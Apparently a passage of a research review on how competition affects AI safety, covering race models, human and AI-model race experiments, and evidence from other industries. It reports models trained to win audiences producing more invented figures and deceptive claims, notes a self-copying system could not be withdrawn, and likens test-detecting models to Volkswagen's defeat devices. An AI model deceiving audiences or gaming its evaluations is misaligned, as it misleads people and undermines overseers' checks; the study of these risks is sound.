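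Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, an accident costs the firm 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 55%. A firm that launches alone without testing loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Suppose also that tests are perfect and that the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The firms would earn the most in total if both tested before launching.

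Competition can keep firms from testing before they launch. If a firm that launches early while the other waits would keep more than about 72% of the market, each firm launches untested whatever the other does. Between about 61% and 72%, each launches early only if it expects the other to. The paper calls this the fear of missing out, and it arises partly because firms that launch together split the expected first-period loss. Below about 61%, both firms wait.

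Similar technology makes premature launches more likely. An early start is most valuable when both systems prove safe, because only then would the firms otherwise compete for the market on equal terms. If the safety of the two systems were unrelated, the two cutoffs would rise to about 75% and 99%. Frontier developers use similar methods, so their systems may well share flaws.

But when private tests are unreliable, similarity also gives a firm a reason to wait, since a rival's launch shows whether its own system is safe. Suppose tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems, a firm that launches first would keep 60% of the market, and the two systems are again either both safe or both unsafe. If the chance that they are unsafe is between about 57% and 61%, neither firm launches in the first period because each hopes the other will take the risk, although they would earn more in total if at least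 one launched.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but the shortfall is in the firms' joint profit. When an accident would greatly harm other people and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm launches early. A delay that costs the industry money can therefore benefit the public, even if the firms are free-riding rather than being cautious.

Damages can correct part of the problem. To align a single firm's incentives with society's, the paper sets damages at the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half of the harm. The same damages also correct what two firms would choose jointly, but each would still want to launch before the other. The paper therefore recommends reducing first-mover advantages, such as by supporting openly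 available models, and regulating risky releases directly if that is not enough. These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage, which would not be true of a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

### Safety spending by firms that build on a model

Many companies sell products built on an AI model that they rent from a developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can make such errors rarer by paying for extra safety training.

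Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win sales from the others, but sales that merely move between agencies add little to the total. In the model, the gain from lower costs is larger for a single firm than for the industry by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

Here m is the number of firms, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. Safety training has diminishing returns, so under a typical setting the firms aim for about 1.9 times the amount that would be best for the industry.

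However, more competitors do not necessarily mean more safety. Going from two firms to five widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for the industry, but lowers the amount each firm aims for by about 20%, because each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs.

The supplier may invest too little in safety because it recovers, through the fees it negotiates, only part of the benefit its safety work brings to every customer. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, bargaining gives it half of the gain, and its training transfers moderately well to customers' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). As long as customers still do some of this work themselves, the supplier does about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry.

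A minimum safety standard raises investment if it requires more than the firms already do, but a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market or lead customers to stop using the model. Subsidies avoid that problem, but the public pays for them.

Frontier developers are the suppliers in this model, and the encouraging result applies to the businesses that buy from them. Tsoy does not model competition between developers in the main analysis, and excludes catastrophic risks. The paper is therefore good evidence that competition can make an ordinary business more careful about a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but weak evidence about a race to build more powerful systems.

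### When rules help and when they only slow useful work

If firms sometimes hold back by themselves, a rule may be unnecessary or even harmful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) try to identify those cases. Their model has the same three ranges of risk as that of Cimpeanu and colleagues. The middle range is the only one in which firms in a short race skip precautions even though they would be better off if they all took them. If skipping precautions makes a firm s times as fast, the chance of disaster in that range is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

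If skipping precautions doubles a firm's speed, these cutoffs are 50% and about 83%. A safety rule helps only between them. Below 50%, it slows down work that, on average, gains the firms more than they lose. Adding competitors raises the upper cutoff, because one careless firm can beat any number of careful ones, so rules help over a wider range.

In a long race, the income firms earn along the way matters more than the final prize, and they tend to be careful even without a rule. Strict monitoring can then make them too cautious, because when risk is low they would earn more as a group by taking more chances.

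These conclusions depend on who is counted, because Han and colleagues measure welfare only by the racers' own payoffs, and a disaster harms either the careless firm or all the racers. By that standard, a 40% chance of disaster is worth taking if it doubles the speed of development. Counting harm to anyone outside the race would make precautions worthwhile at lower levels of risk, so a rule would help in a wider range of cases. The paper shows that safety rules can do damage, but its cutoffs are a poor guide to when a government should act.

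Regulators also rarely know in advance how risky the work is or how much time firms save by skipping precautions. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race that careful firms can influence. A careful firm can sacrifice some of its own speed to slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. It can also speed up another careful firm by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment can make the race safer, but it can also deter firms from taking risks that would have been worthwhile. Rewards avoid that drawback in several of the paper's scenarios.

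### Promises with penalties

A firm can also choose whether to be bound by a safety agreement. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two firms can agree before the race to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A firm that signs and then skips the precautions is slowed down, either by its partner's retaliation or by an outside institution. Firms that refuse to sign face no penalty.

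In the main simulations, a careless firm works at 1.5 times the normal speed, and the penalty for breaking the pact cuts this to 0.5. When the risk is low, most firms go fast and don't sign. Over much of the middle range, where firms would otherwise be too careless, the most successful strategy is to sign, comply and punish firms that break the pact. When the risk is high, firms are careful even without a pact.

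In the middle range, firms that stay outside the pact do not take over, because signatories also skip precautions when they face a firm that won't sign, so refusing brings no advantage. The penalty matters just as much, because some firms sign and then break their word if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The White House accord of September 2026 left firms to police themselves, so it lacked the kind of penalty that makes promises work in this model.

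The advantage over a blanket rule is that no regulator has to estimate the danger first. But in the simulations, a population of 100 players learns which strategies succeed by copying successful competitors. A handful of AI developers cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that has never happened. A firm may also decline to sign because the risk to itself is low, even if the risk to the public is high.

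### The assumptions that decide the outcome

| Model | Who bears the disaster | What being ahead brings | What rivals can observe | Whether customers reward safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms | Higher profits while the lead lasts | Each other's capability, at once or after a delay | No |
| Choi and colleagues | The firm that launched, and the public | A larger market share later | Whether a launched system was safe | No |
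| Tsoy | The firms that use the model | No race, but safer firms win sales | Each other's safety spending | Indirectly, through the firm's reputation |
| Han and colleagues | The careless firm, or all racers | A large final prize | Whether a rival took precautions | No |

Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful result depends heavily on whom a disaster harms. Suppose that only half of the disasters in their example would end the firms' profits, and the other half would harm only outsiders. The hazard the firms care about then falls from 9% to 4.5% a year, although the public still faces the full 9%. Because 4.5% is below the lower cutoff, racing is the only outcome left.

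A larger reward for being ahead can also rule out pacing. If α in the same example rises from 2 to 3, the cutoff for pacing doubles to 10% a year and the cutoff for the end of racing rises to 15%, so a hazard of 9% no longer sustains any restraint. Firms that expect AI to build its own successors may see a larger reward for being ahead. The reward was larger still in the two-firm game in which neither firm would slow down alone, since a lone racer took the whole prize.

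In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. Better information makes that race more dangerous, but it deters cheating when firms can respond to each other. Publishing developers' progress is therefore more likely to help if developers can still change course afterwards.

Tsoy's result depends on customers noticing an accident and knowing which firm to blame. That is realistic for bad advice about a booking, but much less realistic for a catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers.

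## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

The models of racing and restraint assume that each firm finds its best strategy and follows it. Experiments can check whether people choose that way. The closest test is by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race.

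### A race for £2

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

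Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, in which the player would lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose Unsafe a third of the time under a 60% maximum faced a 20% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

These rules imply the following average earnings for players who never change their choice:

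| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
| One always Unsafe, one always Safe | 109.4 and 5.4 | 48.6 and 5.4 | 12.2 and 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so there is no dilemma. When it is 60% or 90%, two reckless players earn much less than two careful ones, but each player is still tempted to play Unsafe because one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move adds only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

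### How people played

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

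They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' moves. After a player chose Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

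A player's position in the race also mattered, but less consistently than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. After either player chose Unsafe, that pattern mostly disappeared or reversed.

These findings came from a search through the data, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that type of regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

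The setback rule may also explain some of the recklessness of players who were behind. Since losers could not suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. A company that is behind in AI does not have this protection, because its system can cause a disaster even if it is not the most advanced.

The experiment's most important limit is that it varied only the risk. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment cannot establish how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they did not test any. A direct test would compare these pairs with people who developed the technology alone, or with pairs who had to follow a common rule.

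The experiment also leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes an AI race a public concern, since a setback cost only the winner money. People might be more careful if strangers could be hurt, or less careful because the harm would fall on someone else.

### Changing the amount of competition

Some older experiments vary the number of rivals, although they are not about technology. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, put 192 Norwegian students into groups of two or four for 15 rounds. Each student started each round with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying four times the bet. Whoever ended the round with the most points won a cash prize.

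The best strategy was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a student who bets less than everyone else wins the round if none of the other three wins the lottery, which happens 51% of the time. Yet students bet 17.8 points on average when they had one rival and 36.7 when they had three. The average rose to about 50 when the experimenters also told groups of four how many points each round's winner had finished with.

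Firms in the race models take risks because it improves their chances of winning, but these students took risks that reduced their chances, and did so more often when competition was stronger. A company with analysts and time to think may avoid such a simple mistake. The effect of news about winners is still relevant to the AI industry, where successful releases get wide publicity.

Adding rivals may increase risk-taking most when small differences in performance decide the winner. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests of two and eight players and varied how much luck affected the result. Players were especially inclined to take more risk in eight-player contests where luck mattered less.

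Evidence on whether competition makes people behave less ethically is mixed. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experimental designs by different research teams. The average effect was small, according to an article by one of the teams, republished by Medical Xpress (2023). Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. A single laboratory experiment, including the AI race experiment, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

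One experiment found that losing might affect honesty more than competing does. After a number-guessing contest, the losers became more dishonest, by about a third of a standard deviation, while the winners did not change. Nobody had yet replicated this result, but it resembles the finding about players who fall behind in the AI race.

Competitors do not always ignore harm to outsiders. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed third parties. Many sellers chose the more expensive, harmless method, and many buyers paid extra for the harmless product. This behavior generally persisted when competition between sellers increased. However, participants knew which product was harmful, whereas AI developers often disagree about whether a system is dangerous at all.

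### AI models in the same race

AI models can play many more races than people can, at little cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time.

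GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next choice. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice, that move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 reacted mainly to the stated risk. It chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices barely changed with the risk.

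A model can also give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. To check for this, Pham and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the rules and about races in progress, and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
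| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen knew the rules but usually could not apply them over several rounds. Its choices also depended on details that should not matter. When Pham and colleagues replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's play only if P meant Safe. They did not give the full test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's. Stronger models may well understand the game better, but the study does not show that.

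Instructions that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. An AI model's choices in such a race may therefore reflect the wording of its prompt as well as the competition.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time at all three sizes.

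Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point per round with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. A tie for first place is also worth less when more players share the prize. Larger groups had longer prompts too, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. Isolating the effect of extra rivals would require keeping the rewards for caution the same for every group size.

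### Simulated regulators

Experiments with a regulator are even rarer, and none of them tests a safety rule on competing developers. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), AI models play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer's payoff rises by 4 if the user adopts its system, falls by 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and falls by 1.5 if the regulator catches it breaking the rules. If the user adopts the system whether or not it is safe, the developer does better by following the rules only when the regulator enforces them more than a third of the time.

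The regulator needs its own incentive to enforce the rules, because enforcement costs it money. In some games, the user could see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the system. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the user, regulator and developer, this encouraged trust, enforcement and safe development. With Mistral Large, it led to little trust. Both models are old by now, and the difference between their results makes it hard to draw a lesson for human regulators. The game also has only one developer, so there is no competitive pressure for the regulator to overcome.

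*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) includes rival firms, but it studies output and prices rather than safety. With six AI-run firms and no regulation, prices were roughly 8% to 20% above the level expected if each firm chose its most profitable output given what the others produced. A rule that made the largest one or two firms choose that output brought production closer to the expected level. AI-run rivals can evidently limit output together when doing so raises their profits. Holding back for safety is harder because a firm that does so may lose money.

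### Training AI models to win customers, votes and attention

Competition may also affect how an AI system behaves if its developer trains it to win. El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay true to the source material.

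The model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou compared the trained model with the original on new examples and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

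The table shows results for text feedback. A model no better than the original would win 50% of the contests.

| Setting and model | Contests won after training | Type of content | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
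| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Winning more often usually came with more harmful content, but the size of the increase varied greatly. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing and a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. The first is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, less than the variation El and Zou found when they repeated the check on the untrained model. Disinformation nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss, although Llama's invented figures became rarer in the same setting.

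The abstract also pairs results from different runs. The 14% rise and the 6.3% gain in sales came from different training methods. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose again, by averages of 18% and 19% respectively. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The harm therefore depends partly on what the audience likes.

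Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulation. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Neither they nor the simulated customers received the product, found out that a claim was false, returned the item or warned others. In a real market, some customers would do these things, and a seller who expected that would have a reason to stay honest. El and Zou note that real users might punish invented claims.

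The experiment also provides less evidence about competition than the paper's subtitle, "Emergent Misalignment When LLMs Compete for Audiences", implies. There were always two competitors, and during training both were the same model. A monopolist that trained a model to sell as much as possible might get equally deceptive pitches. The results do support the claim that training for approval can weaken honesty even when the model is instructed to be honest.

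A company can limit this harm by itself. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### From players to a company's board

A board of directors has far more at stake than someone playing for £2, and it can take months over a decision and hire experts. It can also talk to its rivals, ask lawmakers for a common rule, or commit publicly to a slower schedule, none of which the race experiment allowed. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real company would cut corners.

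Players also had better information than a company's board does. They saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk on the screen, and the unsafe choice was labeled. A board sees its rivals' released products but knows much less about their safety work. If directors assume the worst about that work, they might respond to recklessness that isn't there. The experiment cannot show how common this is, because players could see how much risk their rival had taken.

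The results are useful for checking the models' assumptions. People kept choosing Unsafe at a 90% maximum risk, although two reckless players would do far worse than two careful ones. If company directors behave at all similarly, warning them about the danger to their own company may not be enough, and they may also need some assurance that their rivals will be careful. Players' responses to a rival's last move also suggest this, though the evidence for those responses is weaker. It would be worth asking a board what it would do if a competitor released a system without adequate testing, then comparing its answer with what it later does.

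The experiments with AI models apply most directly to boards that ask them for advice. Buscemi and colleagues raise the possibility that companies will use AI agents to help draft their rules. Since one sentence about an executive's attitude to risk changed the models' choices by 50 points or more, a board could get opposite advice on the same release depending on the prompt's wording.

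## What competition did to safety and quality in other industries

Companies and laboratories leave records of what they did when money or careers were at stake. The most useful studies compare similar cases with more and less competition, which isolates the effect of competition better than following one industry over time.

### Races between scientists

Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out and publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how this competition affects the quality of their work. It uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures, such as the finest detail the experimental data can show.

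Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations it would attract. They treated this as a measure of a protein's promise, since promising proteins draw more rivals. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were over 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

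Promising proteins may be harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size, since larger proteins are harder to model, shrank the gap in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that try to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only a fifth of them. The quality of these groups' work also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. Subtracting their decline leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition and consider a conservative estimate.

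In a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, those who imagined a project that almost certainly had a rival expected to finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no rival. The group with a rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on the researchers' index.

The argument is weakest on actual races. Teams that turned out to have a rival finished about five months faster, but their work was not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that the races they could detect are a poor guide to the races that teams feared. That is plausible, but it leaves the evidence on quality resting mainly on a comparison of promising and unpromising proteins.

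Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to publication by a rival received 21% fewer citations. Scientists rushed even though the losers kept most of the reward, so a race can affect how carefully people work without a winner-take-all prize.

Later teams redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also fix a faulty chatbot after release but can't undo a catastrophe.

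### When customers want a lenient test

In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass, and the state fixes the price. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

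Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points from an average of 93%. That amounts to about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was much larger in some groups than in others, after adjusting for the car, the year and the area:

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 percentage points |
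| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established stations | +0.07 percentage points |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 percentage points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 percentage points |
| Luxury cars | About zero |

The difference between older and newer cars suggests that mechanics probably cheated by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer. After the codes are erased, some of the car's sensors register as not ready until someone has driven it for a while. The test allowed two such sensors in cars built before 2001 but only one in newer cars. That small change made cheating harder, and the effect of competition disappeared in the newer cars.

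New garages responded most strongly to competition, perhaps because they had few regular customers and a high chance of closing. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so garages had less reason to please them.

Bennett and colleagues infer cheating from pass rates because they can't tell which cars should have failed. As a check, they looked at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell as the number of neighboring stations rose. The lack of an increase supports their explanation, but a clean comparison would have shown no change, so areas with more stations may differ in other ways too.

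Car manufacturers face a similar temptation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research in which fiercer competition was associated with more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect a test and change how the car ran. Tests of an AI model would fail in the same way if the model could detect them.

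### When the company under review pays the reviewer

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default on its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrowers pay for them and want high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

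*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) measures the effect of competition by comparing industries where the rating agency Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years where competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was strong.

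Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the value of a good reputation among credit rating agencies. An agency that expects large profits for years has a reason to protect its reputation by refusing to inflate a client's rating. If competition shrinks those future profits, the agency has less reason to refuse.

Becker and Milbourn's result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to account for such differences by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 share, but the disagreement makes their study weaker evidence than the one on emissions tests.

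Competition has improved quality in related businesses. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that it improved the work of stock analysts, and that insurance company ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market. Stock analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and those investors soon find out whether a forecast was right. A bond, by contrast, may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating.

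Ordinary shops also tend to serve their customers better when they have rivals. Bennett and colleagues mention studies in which competing car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock, although competing factories kept less. A shopper notices an empty shelf at once and can go elsewhere, but the owner of a polluting car benefits from a lenient emissions test while other people breathe the fumes.

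### Why the chemical industry's promises failed

When competition pushes firms toward harmful shortcuts, the firms might agree among themselves not to take them. American chemical companies tried this in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program in which their trade association required every member to adopt its codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

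The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but let each one decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox quote a board member who described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." When they evaluated the program, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared the toxic releases of companies inside and outside Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, adjusting for the type and size of their plants. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and in some of the analyses they reduced it more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half during the study period, so a member that looked only at its own progress could have concluded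 that the program worked.

Comparing the pollution of members and non-members of a self-regulation program could be misleading if companies joined because they found pollution especially hard to reduce. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as regulatory pressure on the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its analyses. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

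Accidents followed a different pattern. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that joining the voluntary code reduced accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. A voluntary code may therefore help a company do what is already in its interest.

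From 2005, Responsible Care also required members to be certified by an outside body, which seems to have made little difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*), and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found none on emissions at 821 plants. Outside checks do not necessarily change behavior if a bad result has little consequence for the company.

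### Why nuclear operators had more reason to comply

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. The chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

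Each operator also has a financial interest in the others' safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but a company could benefit from the program's good name while hiding its own poor record.

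INPO could also turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. So an operator that ignored its peers risked losing the income from its reactor.

Nuclear operators also competed with one another less than chemical companies did. When INPO began, most operators were utilities with a local monopoly and prices set by the state. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but did not lose customers to another INPO member. Chemical companies competed for many of the same customers, so one that spent more on safety might have to charge more than its rivals.

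Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but INPO is only one possible cause, since the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a program at once, as usually happens in concentrated industries, few non-members are left to compare with members. There is therefore better evidence that the chemical industry's program failed than that INPO succeeded.

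The comparison can't show which feature of the nuclear system mattered most. The failure of certification in the chemical industry suggests that inspection alone was not enough. INPO's inspections could raise a plant's insurance costs, embarrass its chief executive in front of other executives or lead to its closure.

### Whether strict rules make firms less competitive

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that repays some or all of the cost of complying. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that looks for ways to reduce it may find savings it had overlooked. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, counters the argument companies often make that a strict rule will make them lose business to rivals elsewhere.

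The weaker version of the idea is that rules lead to innovation, and the stronger version is that this innovation leaves firms better off than they would have been without the rules. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues reviewed twenty years of research in 2013 and found fairly clear support for the weaker version but mixed evidence for the stronger one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in a 2017 review that environmental rules had small negative effects on trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They also found that the rules encouraged cleaner technology, but the benefits to regulated firms did not seem to cover what the rules cost them.

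Strict rules therefore usually cost firms something, but much less than people imply when they claim the rules will drive an industry abroad. Most of these costs came from rules that applied to only some competitors, so a rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage.

The hypothesis applies better to some AI rules than to others. A mandatory safety standard leaves developers free to find cheaper ways to meet it, and a more reliable model may also sell better. A limit on the speed of research allows fewer such gains because its purpose is to slow progress.

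Strict rules in a large market can also spread. Federal law has long let California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and since 1977 it has let other states copy them, which more than a dozen have done. Manufacturers did not want to give up California's buyers, and building separate versions for each market is expensive, so they often met the stricter standard elsewhere too. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect.

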